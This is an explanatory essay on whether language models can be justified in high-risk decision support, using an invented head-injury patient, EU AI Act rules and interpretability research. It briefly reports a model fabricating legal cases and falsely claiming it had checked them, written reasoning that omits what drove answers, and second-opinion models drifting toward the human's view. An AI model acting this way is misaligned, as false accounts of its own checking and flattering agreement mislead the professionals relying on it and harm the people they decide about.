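# Can language models be justified in high-risk decision support?

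## What a language model does in a decision support system

A decision support system is software that informs a decision for which a person or an institution remains formally responsible. Examples include software that warns a pharmacist when two medicines clash and software that scores loan applications for a bank clerk. Hospitals, armed forces, courts and public agencies now build such systems around language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to continue text, and usually trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The models summarise cases, recommend actions and give reasons for their recommendations. People disagree about whether this use can be justified when a mistake may deprive someone of life, liberty or livelihood, partly because "using a language model" covers several different jobs.

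Decision support is usually described as a cycle. In *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024), information comes in, the software suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the person learns from the outcome when to trust the software. In many high-risk settings that last step may not happen, since a doctor who sends a patient home, for example, may never hear what happened next. The software may also suggest much less than a decision. *Decision Support System*, a short case study from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a tool that listens to a psychiatric assessment and flags topics for follow-up, leaving the interpretation to the psychiatrist.

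### Which decisions are high-risk

A high-risk decision is one in which an error can seriously harm someone's life, health, liberty, rights or livelihood. The European Union's AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to systems, and more narrowly. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes into the category. A system qualifies if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party safety assessment under EU law, which takes in many medical devices. It also qualifies if its intended use appears in an annex to the Act. That list, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives in full, has eight areas:

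- biometrics, including remote identification and emotion recognition
- critical infrastructure, such as road traffic, water and electricity
- education, including admissions, grading and exam monitoring
- employment, from job advertisements and recruitment to promotion and dismissal
- essential services: public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls and emergency triage
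- law enforcement, including the assessment of evidence and of the risk that someone will offend
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Military targeting is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses because the Act does not cover systems that serve only military purposes, though a targeting decision is high-risk in the ordinary sense. In the Commission's view, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The legal duties for the listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

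### Written rules and learned language

Older decision support systems produced only language that people had written or that rules generated from it. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, identified the bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) recounts that MYCIN used hand-written rules and could explain a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes alerts and reminders, such as warnings about interacting drugs, as traditional in hospitals. These are the same kind of system. Such systems were often wrong because their crude rules missed much of what matters in real cases, but an engineer could find the rule that caused an error.

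The Swedish public employment service combines a learned prediction with a template-based explanation. Since 2020, it has used a neural network, a model that learns numerical weights from examples, to predict whether a newly registered jobseeker will find work within six months. The jobseeker receives an explanation based on a template that agency staff wrote, with the main factors filled in.

A language model gives a decision support system machine-learned linguistic behaviour, which means that what the system says, or how it interprets what people say to it, comes from patterns learned from data and not from rules someone wrote. Berman suggests using a language model only to turn a user's question into a formal query, which a rule-based program would then answer. A system that also writes its answers with a language model can tell a doctor that a patient may safely go home, even though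 no one wrote that sentence or a rule that produces it.

### How the model produces an answer

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, roughly a word or part of one, in books, web pages and other text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The model learns to continue text plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a medical note may not be true of the patient.

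Developers then train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Because raters cannot always tell a correct answer from a well-phrased one, the training can also reward answers that are well phrased but wrong.

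When somebody puts a question to the finished model, it produces the answer one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, break each step into parts. The model computes a score z for every token in a fixed vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoder, picks a token, often by a weighted random draw. The standard conversion is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

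where T, the temperature, controls how far the draw favours high scores. Suppose the answer has got as far as "This patient needs" and only two continuations have any real chance: "reassurance", with a score of 2.0, and "imaging", with 1.5. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 62% and 38%. Over ten runs of the same case, about four would set off towards a scan. The chosen token then joins the text that the model is continuing, so the rest of the advice, including any reasons, follows on from it. (Many current models write out long working before they answer, in which case the fork may come earlier.) With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal calculate, a passage of only 20 tokens has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible versions, so nobody can approve the sentences in advance as the Swedish agency's staff could approve their template.

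Outputs can still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the scores, and that order depends on how the server groups the requests it is handling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a user may therefore get two different answers to the same prompt solely because of other users' traffic. Reusing stored computation has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran every request alone and found that outputs repeated token for token when that storage was off. The same paper cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the serving software changed.

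*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these disturbances across several models and processors and found them negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Tokens in this middle range often affect only harmless choices of wording, but in the example above the choice is between reassurance and a scan.

Answers can also differ for reasons other than chance. The system may have retrieved a different document, a new laboratory result may have come in, or the provider may have updated the model without notice. Some of these changes ought to affect the advice. To find out whether it would get the same answer tomorrow, a clinic has to keep the model version, documents, serving software and temperature the same, and even an answer that is the same every time may be wrong.

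### One patient, six roles

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and found 17 roles for the model, including explainer, knowledge checker and second opinion. When they tried different roles on real diagnostic cases, they found that the role could change the model's output. For a clinic, six broader roles are enough.

Ruth Alder, an invented patient aged 71, comes to a walk-in clinic with a headache two days after hitting her head on a cupboard door. She takes warfarin, which slows clotting, so a small bleed inside her skull could keep growing. The clinic's protocol calls for a head scan for anyone on such a drug.

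Ms Alder types her complaint into a tablet in the waiting room: she banged her head, didn't black out, and takes something to thin her blood. The model uses this text to fill in a form. It might miss the "didn't" and record a blackout, or leave the medicines field empty because she named no drug. Ms Alder would probably spot either error if the clinic showed her the form, and a nurse might catch it by asking her again. The doctor sees only the form, so has no reason to suspect a mistake.

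Next the system retrieves her records and the protocols it matches to her case. It may fetch the protocol for headache instead of the one for head injury, which a doctor who knows both will notice. It may also miss the cardiologist's letter that mentions warfarin, because the letter is a scanned image. Nothing on the screen shows that a document is missing. Whoever maintains the search index is best placed to find out, by testing it with queries whose right answers they already know.

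The model summarises Ms Alder's sixty-page file: woman of 71, minor head injury two days ago, mild headache, no loss of consciousness, no vomiting. All of this is true, but the summary omits that she takes warfarin. A summary can also include invented details, which a doctor may notice if they sound odd. No one will notice the missing warfarin without opening the file or asking Ms Alder what she takes.

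The system then recommends sending the patient home with advice to come back if she feels worse. The doctor can check this step more easily, because she can compare the recommendation with her own view of the case. How much that helps depends on the type of error. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a benchmark of clinical decisions, sorted 200 errors by language models into types that include unnecessary tests and treatments, wrong diagnoses, and failures to detect small but important changes in a patient's condition. A doctor can see an unnecessary test in the recommendation, but she will catch a missed change only if she has noticed it herself.

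The system's explanation for its recommendation is that Ms Alder did not black out and has not vomited. Explaining a recommendation is a separate task from making it, and sometimes a separate program does it. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (2025) describes a heart-failure tool in which one model predicts the risk of death and four language-model agents comment on the prediction, for instance on how certain it is. The doctor can check whether the stated reasons are true of the patient and medically sound, but she cannot tell from the screen whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that those reasons are what produced the advice.

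In the last role, the model checks a person's work. The doctor writes her own plan to discharge Ms Alder, and the system compares it with the file. A false alarm takes the doctor a minute to check, and she will recognise it as false. If the system misses a real problem, she may well take that as confirmation of her plan, and the next people who could notice the mistake are Ms Alder's family, when Ms Alder becomes confused on Thursday. Chappidi and colleagues also warn that a model asked for a second opinion may shift towards the human judgement it is shown, which would make a checker least useful when the doctor is wrong.

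### Why a summary can decide a case

The EU's approach partly ranks these roles by how close they come to the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of draft examples, classifies a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular benefit claim as high-risk. It exempts a system that summarises medical reports for a decision on healthcare benefits, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. That reasoning holds only if the handler does open the reports, and an office that buys a summariser is usually hoping to save that reading. The Commission is more cautious about courts. Its companion page, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, treats transcribing a hearing as outside the high-risk category, but says this could change if the system also summarises or selects the key arguments.

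The wariness seems right, and Herbert Simon's three stages of a decision help to show why: intelligence (recognising the problem and gathering information), design (working out the options) and choice. Eigner and Händler describe ways for a language model to assist in all three. A recommendation comes at the choice stage, when Ms Alder's doctor still has the facts to check it against and can reject it if it is bad. The summary comes at the intelligence stage. If it omits warfarin, the doctor may never consider a scan and may send Ms Alder home on what looks to everyone, including the doctor, like the doctor's own independent judgement.

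### Three senses of "justified"

Someone who asks whether the clinic's use of the system is justified may want to know whether there is good reason to believe its output, for example that the summary is complete or that discharge is safe. That reason might come from the system's record on similar patients or from following the steps that led to its advice. One of the main disputes is whether a good record is enough when nobody can follow those steps.

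They may instead be asking whether the use is morally defensible to the people it affects, which accuracy alone does not settle. The Swedish caseworkers in Berman's thesis had to use a tool that listed ten factors behind each assessment without explaining how any of them contributed, and one complained that they couldn't tell what decided the outcome when the answer was no. A jobseeker refused support on that basis could reasonably object even if the prediction was accurate. Berman also imagines an agency rejecting a man's claim for sickness benefit. The stated reason is that he could do other work, but the caseworker actually suspects him of fraud because of his neighbourhood. Even if the stated reason is a good argument for the refusal, the man has been misled about why it happened.

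The third sense of "justified" is legal. Many countries require public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, partly so that people can contest them. The Commission warns that a use is not lawful just because the system appears among its examples. Being lawful also does not make a use justified in the other two senses. A clinic could meet every legal requirement and still use a summariser that leaves out the warfarin.

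People hold four positions on whether language models should be used in high-risk decisions. The first is that an interpretable model, whose actual steps from input to output a person can follow, should make the judgement, with a language model at most handling the conversation around it. The second is that measured benefit to people is enough to justify using a system, even if nobody can follow its steps. The third is that a language model can advise, provided that a person with the knowledge and authority to overrule it makes the decision. The fourth is that no one should use a language model for certain decisions, however accurate it becomes.

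## The case for keeping the judgement in an interpretable model

The argument for interpretable models starts from the fact that every model gets some cases wrong. A doctor who knows that her software is right about 80% of patients still does not know whether it is right about the man in front of her. The software's reasons can help her decide. If it rates him as low-risk because he is young, and she notices that the date of birth on file is wrong, she knows to ignore the rating. But this works only if his age produced the rating. If the software added "he is young" afterwards because it sounded plausible, she cannot tell from the wrong date of birth whether the rating is sound.

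Berman concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions need the reasons that actually produced a prediction, and that language models cannot reliably supply them. Questioning the model is not enough. In 2023, two American lawyers used ChatGPT to find precedents for a passenger's claim against an airline, and it gave them six cases that did not exist. When they asked whether one of these was real, ChatGPT answered that it had double-checked and that the case was in the legal databases. In experiments, some models' written reasoning has also left out something that influenced the answer.

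### Why Rudin rejects added explanations

Many developers keep the opaque model and train a simpler model to imitate it, then show users the simpler model as an explanation. Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this cannot work. Nobody would need the original if the simpler model matched it in every case. A simpler model that matches in 90% of cases gives a wrong account of the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

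An imitation can also reach the same outputs in a different way. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, and because their model used race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. In that case, "because you are black" would misstate how the score works, though it might still accurately describe who gets high scores.

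COMPAS is a black box mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin thinks the secrecy does practical harm. The score does not account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know it is missing. The score is also calculated from more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, and a defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to show that an error mattered.

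Rudin concedes that added explanations can be useful. A neural network that read chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable", which marked the type of X-ray machine, and Rudin says even an approximate explanation would have exposed this. So an approximate explanation can help developers find a general fault in a model, but it is much less useful to a doctor deciding whether to believe one prediction.

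### Wahde and Virgolin's five principles

Wahde and Virgolin (2021), in *The five Is*, extend the argument to programs that hold conversations. They propose five principles:

- Interpretability: the program reaches its decisions through steps that people can read, such as finding, sorting and comparing.
- Inherent capability to explain: the program can describe those steps to a user in ordinary language.
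- Independent data: the facts sit apart from the procedures, so that staff can replace one without rebuilding the other.
- Interactive learning: a person teaches the program new procedures in conversation, which avoids training it on masses of text that nobody can check.
- Inquisitiveness: the program asks questions to fill gaps in its knowledge, and stores nothing until a person has confirmed it.

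The first two principles matter most in a high-risk decision. To answer "which is the second largest city in France?", Wahde and Virgolin's example program finds all French cities, sorts them by population, takes the second item and returns its name. As printed, the procedure sorts in ascending order, which would give the second smallest city. The error unintentionally supports the principle, because although readable steps do not prevent mistakes, anyone who reads these can find the mistake and correct it by changing one word.

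### How Berman's method turns a prediction into a reason

Predicting whether a patient will be glad to have had an operation is harder than looking up a city, and it requires a program that learns from earlier patients. Berman uses a generalised linear model, a type of formula common in medicine. It multiplies each fact about a case by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction.

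A true statement about a formula can still mislead. Berman imagines a bank that adds up the digits of each applicant's income and lends only if the total is even. An applicant who earns €31,000 gets her loan, since 3 + 1 = 4, and the bank truthfully tells her that it based its decision on her income. She will naturally conclude that she earns enough, but the bank never considered whether she did. Berman wants explanations that lead people to true conclusions about the model.

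The method borrows two terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A datum is a fact about this case that supports the prediction, and a warrant is the general pattern that connects the fact to the outcome. Suppose that a clinic predicts satisfaction with spinal surgery from two features, back pain on a scale of 0 to 10 and the number of months a patient has had leg pain. With invented weights, the formula might be

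log(p / (1 − p)) = 3 − 0.3 × back pain − 0.05 × months of leg pain

where p is the probability that the patient will be satisfied. The average patient has back pain of 6 and has had leg pain for 12 months, which makes the right-hand side 0.6 and p about 65%. Mr Lund, who is also invented, has back pain of 3 and has had leg pain for 18 months. His total is 1.2, so his p is about 77%.

To find the reasons, the program compares him with the average patient, one feature at a time:

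| Feature | Average patient | Mr Lund | Contribution to his total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back pain (0–10) | 6 | 3 | −0.3 × (3 − 6) = +0.9 |
| Leg pain (months) | 12 | 18 | −0.05 × (18 − 12) = −0.3 |

Mr Lund's back pain score is below average and raises his total, so the datum is "Mr Lund has relatively mild back pain". The warrant comes from the sign of the weight. Because −0.3 is negative, the program can report that the model associates milder back pain with a higher probability of satisfaction. It can also report a limit on the size of the effect. The curve that turns totals into probabilities never has a slope above ¼, so one point of back pain changes p by at most 0.3 × ¼, or 7.5 percentage points. The program can also report that his leg pain lowers his total.

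A surgeon who hears only the datum will probably guess the warrant, and Berman proves that the guess will be right. If a below-average value raises the total, the feature's weight must be negative, and that weight is the same for every patient. This isn't guaranteed in a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Mild back pain might count as a good sign for Mr Lund and a bad sign for someone older, so the same datum could lead the surgeon to a false conclusion about the model.

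Now suppose Mr Lund mentions that he took strong painkillers before filling in the form, and that his back pain is usually about 7. The surgeon can see that the prediction relied on the low pain score. Replacing the 3 with a 7 lowers the total to 0 and the probability to 50%. Rudin argues that people often need to combine a prediction with information that is not in the database, and that with an opaque model they cannot work out how much difference that information should make.

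An explanation can be faithful to the model and still give a bad reason. When two features tend to occur together, such as severe back pain and long-lasting back pain, the fitting procedure may give one of them a weight with the wrong sign, even though both are associated with dissatisfaction. Berman therefore prefers the wording "the model associates", which describes the model rather than patients in general. This keeps the explanation accurate, but the surgeon still has to know enough about backs to notice that the pattern is odd.

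### The Swedish spinal surgery tool

Doctors and patients at Swedish spine clinics already use software of this kind together, in consultations of about 20 minutes, to decide between surgery and other treatment. It covers four disorders and predicts whether the patient will be satisfied a year after surgery, how much the pain will have improved, and how long the hospital stay will be. The clinics' version gives only general information about its models. *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025) describes a prototype that also explains the predictions for each patient.

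One example is a hypothetical 45-year-old with spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. The prototype puts the chance of a successful outcome at 55%, against 61% for an average patient. The factors it lists in the patient's favour are no previous spine surgery, relatively low disability and no other illness. Those it lists against are treatment at a university hospital and relatively long-lasting leg and back pain. This two-sided display is close to the computer scientist Tim Miller's proposal that software should offer evidence for and against a person's own hypotheses. One click opens the warrants, which put the largest possible change in the probability at 33 percentage points for disability and 7 for the type of clinic.

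The item about the university hospital is faithful because the formula uses it, but a patient might take it as advice to go elsewhere, when university hospitals may operate on harder cases. The predictions have a similar limitation because the formulas were fitted to data from people who had surgery. They estimate how an operation will turn out, but a patient deciding whether to have one also needs to know how they would do without it. Berman suggests estimating the effect of treatment as future work.

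The data come from Swespine, a national registry that covers about 95% of Swedish spine surgery units, according to *Outcomes after anterior cervical discectomy and fusion*. But for neck operations in 2022, the one-year follow-up rate was only 59 to 66%. If disappointed patients are less likely to reply, a formula trained on the replies will overestimate how well patients do, and listing the factors behind each prediction will not reveal this bias.

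The predictions are not very accurate either. For satisfaction, the models have an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69. This means that if you pick one satisfied and one dissatisfied patient at random, the model gives the satisfied patient the higher probability about two times in three, while random guessing would do so half the time. Surgeons therefore have plenty of reason to question individual results. Berman reports no opaque model trained on the same patients, so it is unclear whether one would be more accurate than the simple formulas.

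Berman invited five orthopaedic surgeons to try an early version. Three came to a workshop and a fourth sent comments by email. One of the four was a co-author who had not helped build the prototype. Each surgeon saw a randomly generated patient and wrote down how they would explain the prediction to that patient. Only one read his answer aloud. He said the patient's 76% chance of satisfaction was worse than average because of long-lasting back pain, other illnesses and age, which matched what was on his screen.

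The other comments were mixed. Two surgeons were unsure how to explain where the predictions came from. One of them asked whether to say that the model relied on patients who had given similar answers, when in fact it uses everyone with the same diagnosis. Another surgeon asked whether the effect of age was really a curve rather than a straight line. Berman checked and found a slight curve, with satisfaction peaking at around 35. This question is probably the workshop's best evidence for the method, because the surgeon had understood an assumption in the model well enough to challenge it.

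Still, a workshop with four surgeons and made-up patients can show only a little. It didn't include deliberately wrong predictions to test whether the reasons helped surgeons reject them, or compare the prototype with a version that gave no reasons. The workshop suggests that surgeons can read the display. The argument also requires that the display help them judge which predictions to trust, and that remains untested.

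### What is left for a language model

Wahde and Virgolin divide a conversational program into three stages: reading the input, deciding, and wording the output. They accept opaque models for reading and wording but are "adamant" that such models should not make decisions. Berman is stricter, allowing a language model only to translate the user's questions into formal queries and to choose among replies that the rule-based program has already found to be valid. If a patient asks why the prediction is high, for example, the program might list mild back pain, low disability and the general pattern behind either as valid replies, and the language model would pick one.

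Berman is wary of letting a language model word the reply, because it could contradict the program's results. A small change in wording can turn "the model associates mild back pain with satisfaction", which describes a formula, into "patients with mild back pain are usually satisfied", a claim about patients that may be false.

Even these limited jobs carry some risk. If the language model misinterprets the question, the user gets a correct answer to the wrong question. Showing her the program's interpretation of her question would help, and Wahde and Virgolin want the program to ask for clarification when the match is imperfect. A language model that always picked the reasons in favour of surgery would also give a one-sided picture, even if every sentence were true. Berman thinks that choosing among valid replies cannot produce an invalid one, but this holds only for each reply individually.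 Berman leaves testing how well language models do these jobs to future research.

### Free text, images and unusual cases

Formulas need tidy inputs, but much of what matters in medicine is in letters, scans and conversation. For images, Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of pictures from their training. One such network identifies a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and the weighted sum of these resemblances determines the answer. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. They are only partly interpretable, because a user can see which parts the network matched but not why it counts them as similar. A doctor checking a scan for a small bleed may want to know exactly why.

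For text, the natural way to keep the judgement interpretable is to have a language model extract the facts and a formula or rule make the judgement. Ruth Alder's case shows that this may achieve little. Her clinic's rule about head scans was already interpretable, but it did not help her because the summary had left out the warfarin. The hard part was reading the file, and this design still gives that task to the language model. Wahde and Virgolin recognise the problem and say that researchers should look for ways to identify and reduce the risk where an opaque component may influence the decision. At the clinic, the program could show the doctor each extracted fact beside the passage it came from, and flag an empty medicines field as something to ask Ms Alder about. That would be an improvement on a fluent summary, but it depends on someone doing the checking.

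Unusual cases are harder for an interpretable model, because a formula with two features can't account for a third, however important it is for a particular patient. Rudin answers that a person can see what the formula omits and allow for it, as the surgeon did with Mr Lund's painkillers. This works when the person knows about the missing fact and understands why it matters. A junior doctor with a rare case may do neither, and she would have the most use for a system trained on a wide range of texts.

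### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. An algorithm found the list by minimising

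share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The result is not obviously fair, since a man of 19 with no record counts as a future arrest. But anybody can see that and object to it, which is much harder to do with a secret score.

Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, in which the choice of algorithm made at most a 1% difference. The team gained more from models they could read, because these exposed errors in the data. Entrants in a 2018 credit-scoring contest were asked to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team won a prize with an interpretable model that performed just as well as a black box.

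Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields, without claiming that one always exists. Many different models can usually fit a limited dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model.

These replies are convincing for tabular data, and an agency that scores jobseekers or defendants from a few dozen columns should have to explain why it needs anything more complicated. They are much less convincing for language models, because none of Rudin's comparisons includes one and the Rashomon argument concerns models that learn from the same data. A language model that reads a patient's whole file has information that a formula with ten columns never receives. Wahde and Virgolin admit that it is "far from clear" whether systems built on their principles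 could match the performance of opaque ones, and they call for research on the question.

### What would defeat the position

Rudin proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But the stricter rule would permit one for a task if a capable team had seriously tried to build an interpretable system, including one that used a language model to extract the facts, and the black box still made clearly fewer harmful errors.

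Wahde and Virgolin's ban on opaque decision-making has no such exception, and neither their case nor Berman's rests on accuracy alone. To test the claim that people need real reasons to judge particular outputs, researchers could give surgeons a set of predictions, some wrong because of errors a surgeon could detect, such as a pain score typed into the wrong box. Some surgeons would see only the probability and the model's past accuracy, some would also see the datum and warrant, and others would get fluent reasons from a language model. If the surgeons with the real reasons were no better than the others at rejecting the wrong predictions, the claim would fail for that kind of decision. A jobseeker refused support might still be owed the real reason, whether or not it helps anyone catch mistakes.

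## The case that measured benefit is enough

On the opposing view, a hospital may use a system that nobody can understand if its patients measurably do better with it than without it. The comparison is with what they would actually get without the system, which may be a tired doctor, a long wait or no help at all.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine often relies on results it cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it helps is still uncertain. Treatments based on theory have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but trials showed that this was false.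 London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, a careful test of whether something works is worth more than a plausible account of why it should. A blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones can therefore lead to avoidable deaths.

A critic might reply that a psychiatrist can say why she chose lithium for a patient, even though she can't say how it acts on the brain. When a model recommends sending Ruth Alder home, her doctor doesn't know what in the file led to that advice. London answers that doctors' judgements about individuals are often just as obscure. Patients differ from the people in trials, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses by drawing on associations that no one can inspect, and equally qualified colleagues might adjust differently.

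London also disputes the lesson that Rich Caruana and colleagues drew from a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The network was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. Their death rate was lower because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network was right about who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use its ratings to decide who needs intensive care. He sensibly advises hospitals to test each use separately, but a trial might reveal this mistake only after asthmatic patients came to harm, whereas a readable model could show it beforehand.

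London wants regulators to limit each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He was writing about systems that classify scans and medical records. A language model accepts any question a doctor types, and its provider may change it without notice, whereas the chemical makeup of a drug such as aspirin stays the same. His argument could therefore support one version of a model for one task, such as summarising head-injury files, but not a general chatbot on the ward computer. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, instead finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

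### Trusting a process without following it

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman developed, offers a general reason why results might be enough. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a bus coming is justified in believing that it is coming, even if she doesn't know how eyes work. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies the idea to algorithms and calls the result computational reliabilism. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time.

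Durán does not think a high score proves reliability. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to tell the faces of "criminals" from other people's. It reached an AUC of 0.954, far above the 0.65 to 0.69 of the Swedish surgery models. Durán denies that this result justifies believing a man is a criminal because of his face, since what counts as criminal depends on laws and social conditions that were not part of the network's input. Besides technical performance, he looks for a sound connection with the field's knowledge and for scrutiny by other people, such as attempts to replicate the results. He gives no rule for weighing these against each other, so two hospitals could disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model is reliable.

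Rathkopf (2025), in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, extends the account to generative AI, though his main examples come from biology and weather forecasting. He thinks generative models will always invent some of their output, so he judges the whole workflow around the model. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, sometimes produces detailed structures where none exist. It also gives each region a confidence score, and its developers checked that low scores pick out the regions with no fixed shape, using proteins outside the training data. Biologists therefore know which parts of a prediction to treat with caution.

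A clinic could similarly have a program compare every summary with the pharmacy's records and hold back any that omits a blood thinner. The clinic can design this check only because doctors already know that blood thinners matter after a head injury. Rathkopf warns that it may be impossible to build a reliable workflow where nobody has such knowledge. This is a concern for tools meant to judge whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

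Other philosophers think reliability is not enough. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends the rival standard that people need access to the reasons for what they believe. In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) want systems to flag their limits in each case and let users check and contest the output.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) point out in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the version of computational reliabilism Durán and Nico Formanek published in 2018 already expects people to give reasons for thinking that a process is reliable. Ms Alder's doctor would need grounds for trusting the summariser, such as its record on similar files, but not the steps behind this particular summary.

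### Compared with what?

A model should be compared with real doctors rather than an ideal one. Real doctors get tired, disagree with one another and have prejudices, and many patients cannot reach one at all. Withholding a useful tool from those patients also harms them, although the harm is hard to see because it looks like ordinary bad luck.

Language models have made better decisions than people in some laboratory tests. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests. All five models were better at learning which decks of cards paid off in the long run. In a test of betting on which colour of box hid a coin, three models beat the people, one matched them and one did worse. The two highest scorers staked about 90% of what they could even when the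 odds were only six to four. Betting that heavily can work over many rounds, but a patient has only one. The games also have a known best strategy, and the human players were not experts making decisions in their own field, so the results are weak evidence of how models would perform in a clinic.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a language model is justified. Suppose a walk-in clinic has only a nurse at night, and she mishandles 12 of every 100 head injuries. She would mishandle 8 with a language model and 5 with a phone line to an on-call doctor. If the hospital can afford the phone line, the model should be compared with that and not just with the nurse working alone. A manager who has just closed the line can hardly cite its absence as a reason to buy the model. Rudin would also want the comparison to include an interpretable formula.

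Beating the baseline may also mean little in absolute terms. As Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) note in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone and still do badly.

### Fewer errors, more harm

Even with the right baseline, counting errors can give the wrong answer. Suppose that doctors alone make errors in 8% of cases, with an average harm of 1 on some agreed scale. With a model they make errors in 5% of cases, with an average harm of 2. The expected harm per patient is the error rate multiplied by the average harm:

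- doctors alone: 0.08 × 1 = 0.08
- doctors with the model: 0.05 × 2 = 0.10

The model prevents three of every eight errors, but total harm rises by a quarter. Total harm would stay the same only if the model's errors were 1.6 times (0.08 / 0.05) as harmful as the doctors'.

This could happen at Ms Alder's clinic if the model prevented many needless scans but missed more bleeds. Let a needless scan count as 0.5 and a missed bleed as 5.5. For 1,000 patients, the invented figures might be:

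| | Needless scans | Missed bleeds | All errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 72 | 8 | 80 | 36 + 44 = 80 |
| Doctors with the model | 35 | 15 | 50 | 17.5 + 82.5 = 100 |

The result depends on the weights given to each harm. Here a missed bleed counts as 11 times as bad as a needless scan. If it counted as less than about 5.3 times as bad, the model would do less harm than the doctors alone. Researchers can count scans and bleeds in a trial, but somebody has to choose the weights, and patients and hospital managers may choose different ones.

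A model's errors could be worse than a doctor's. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that stricter accuracy requirements may make users more likely to trust the misinformation that remains. In a clinic, more of the remaining mistakes would then reach the patient.

A model's errors may also lean in one direction. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, had six models and 100 people do simulated tasks: flying a drone, triaging patients and investing money. Five of the models ranked in roughly the same order from cautious to bold on all three tasks, and the models' attitudes varied less than the people's. The experiment did not measure harm to patients, but if a bold model tended to send too many people home, it would do so at every clinic that used it, whereas a hundred doctors would err in different directions.

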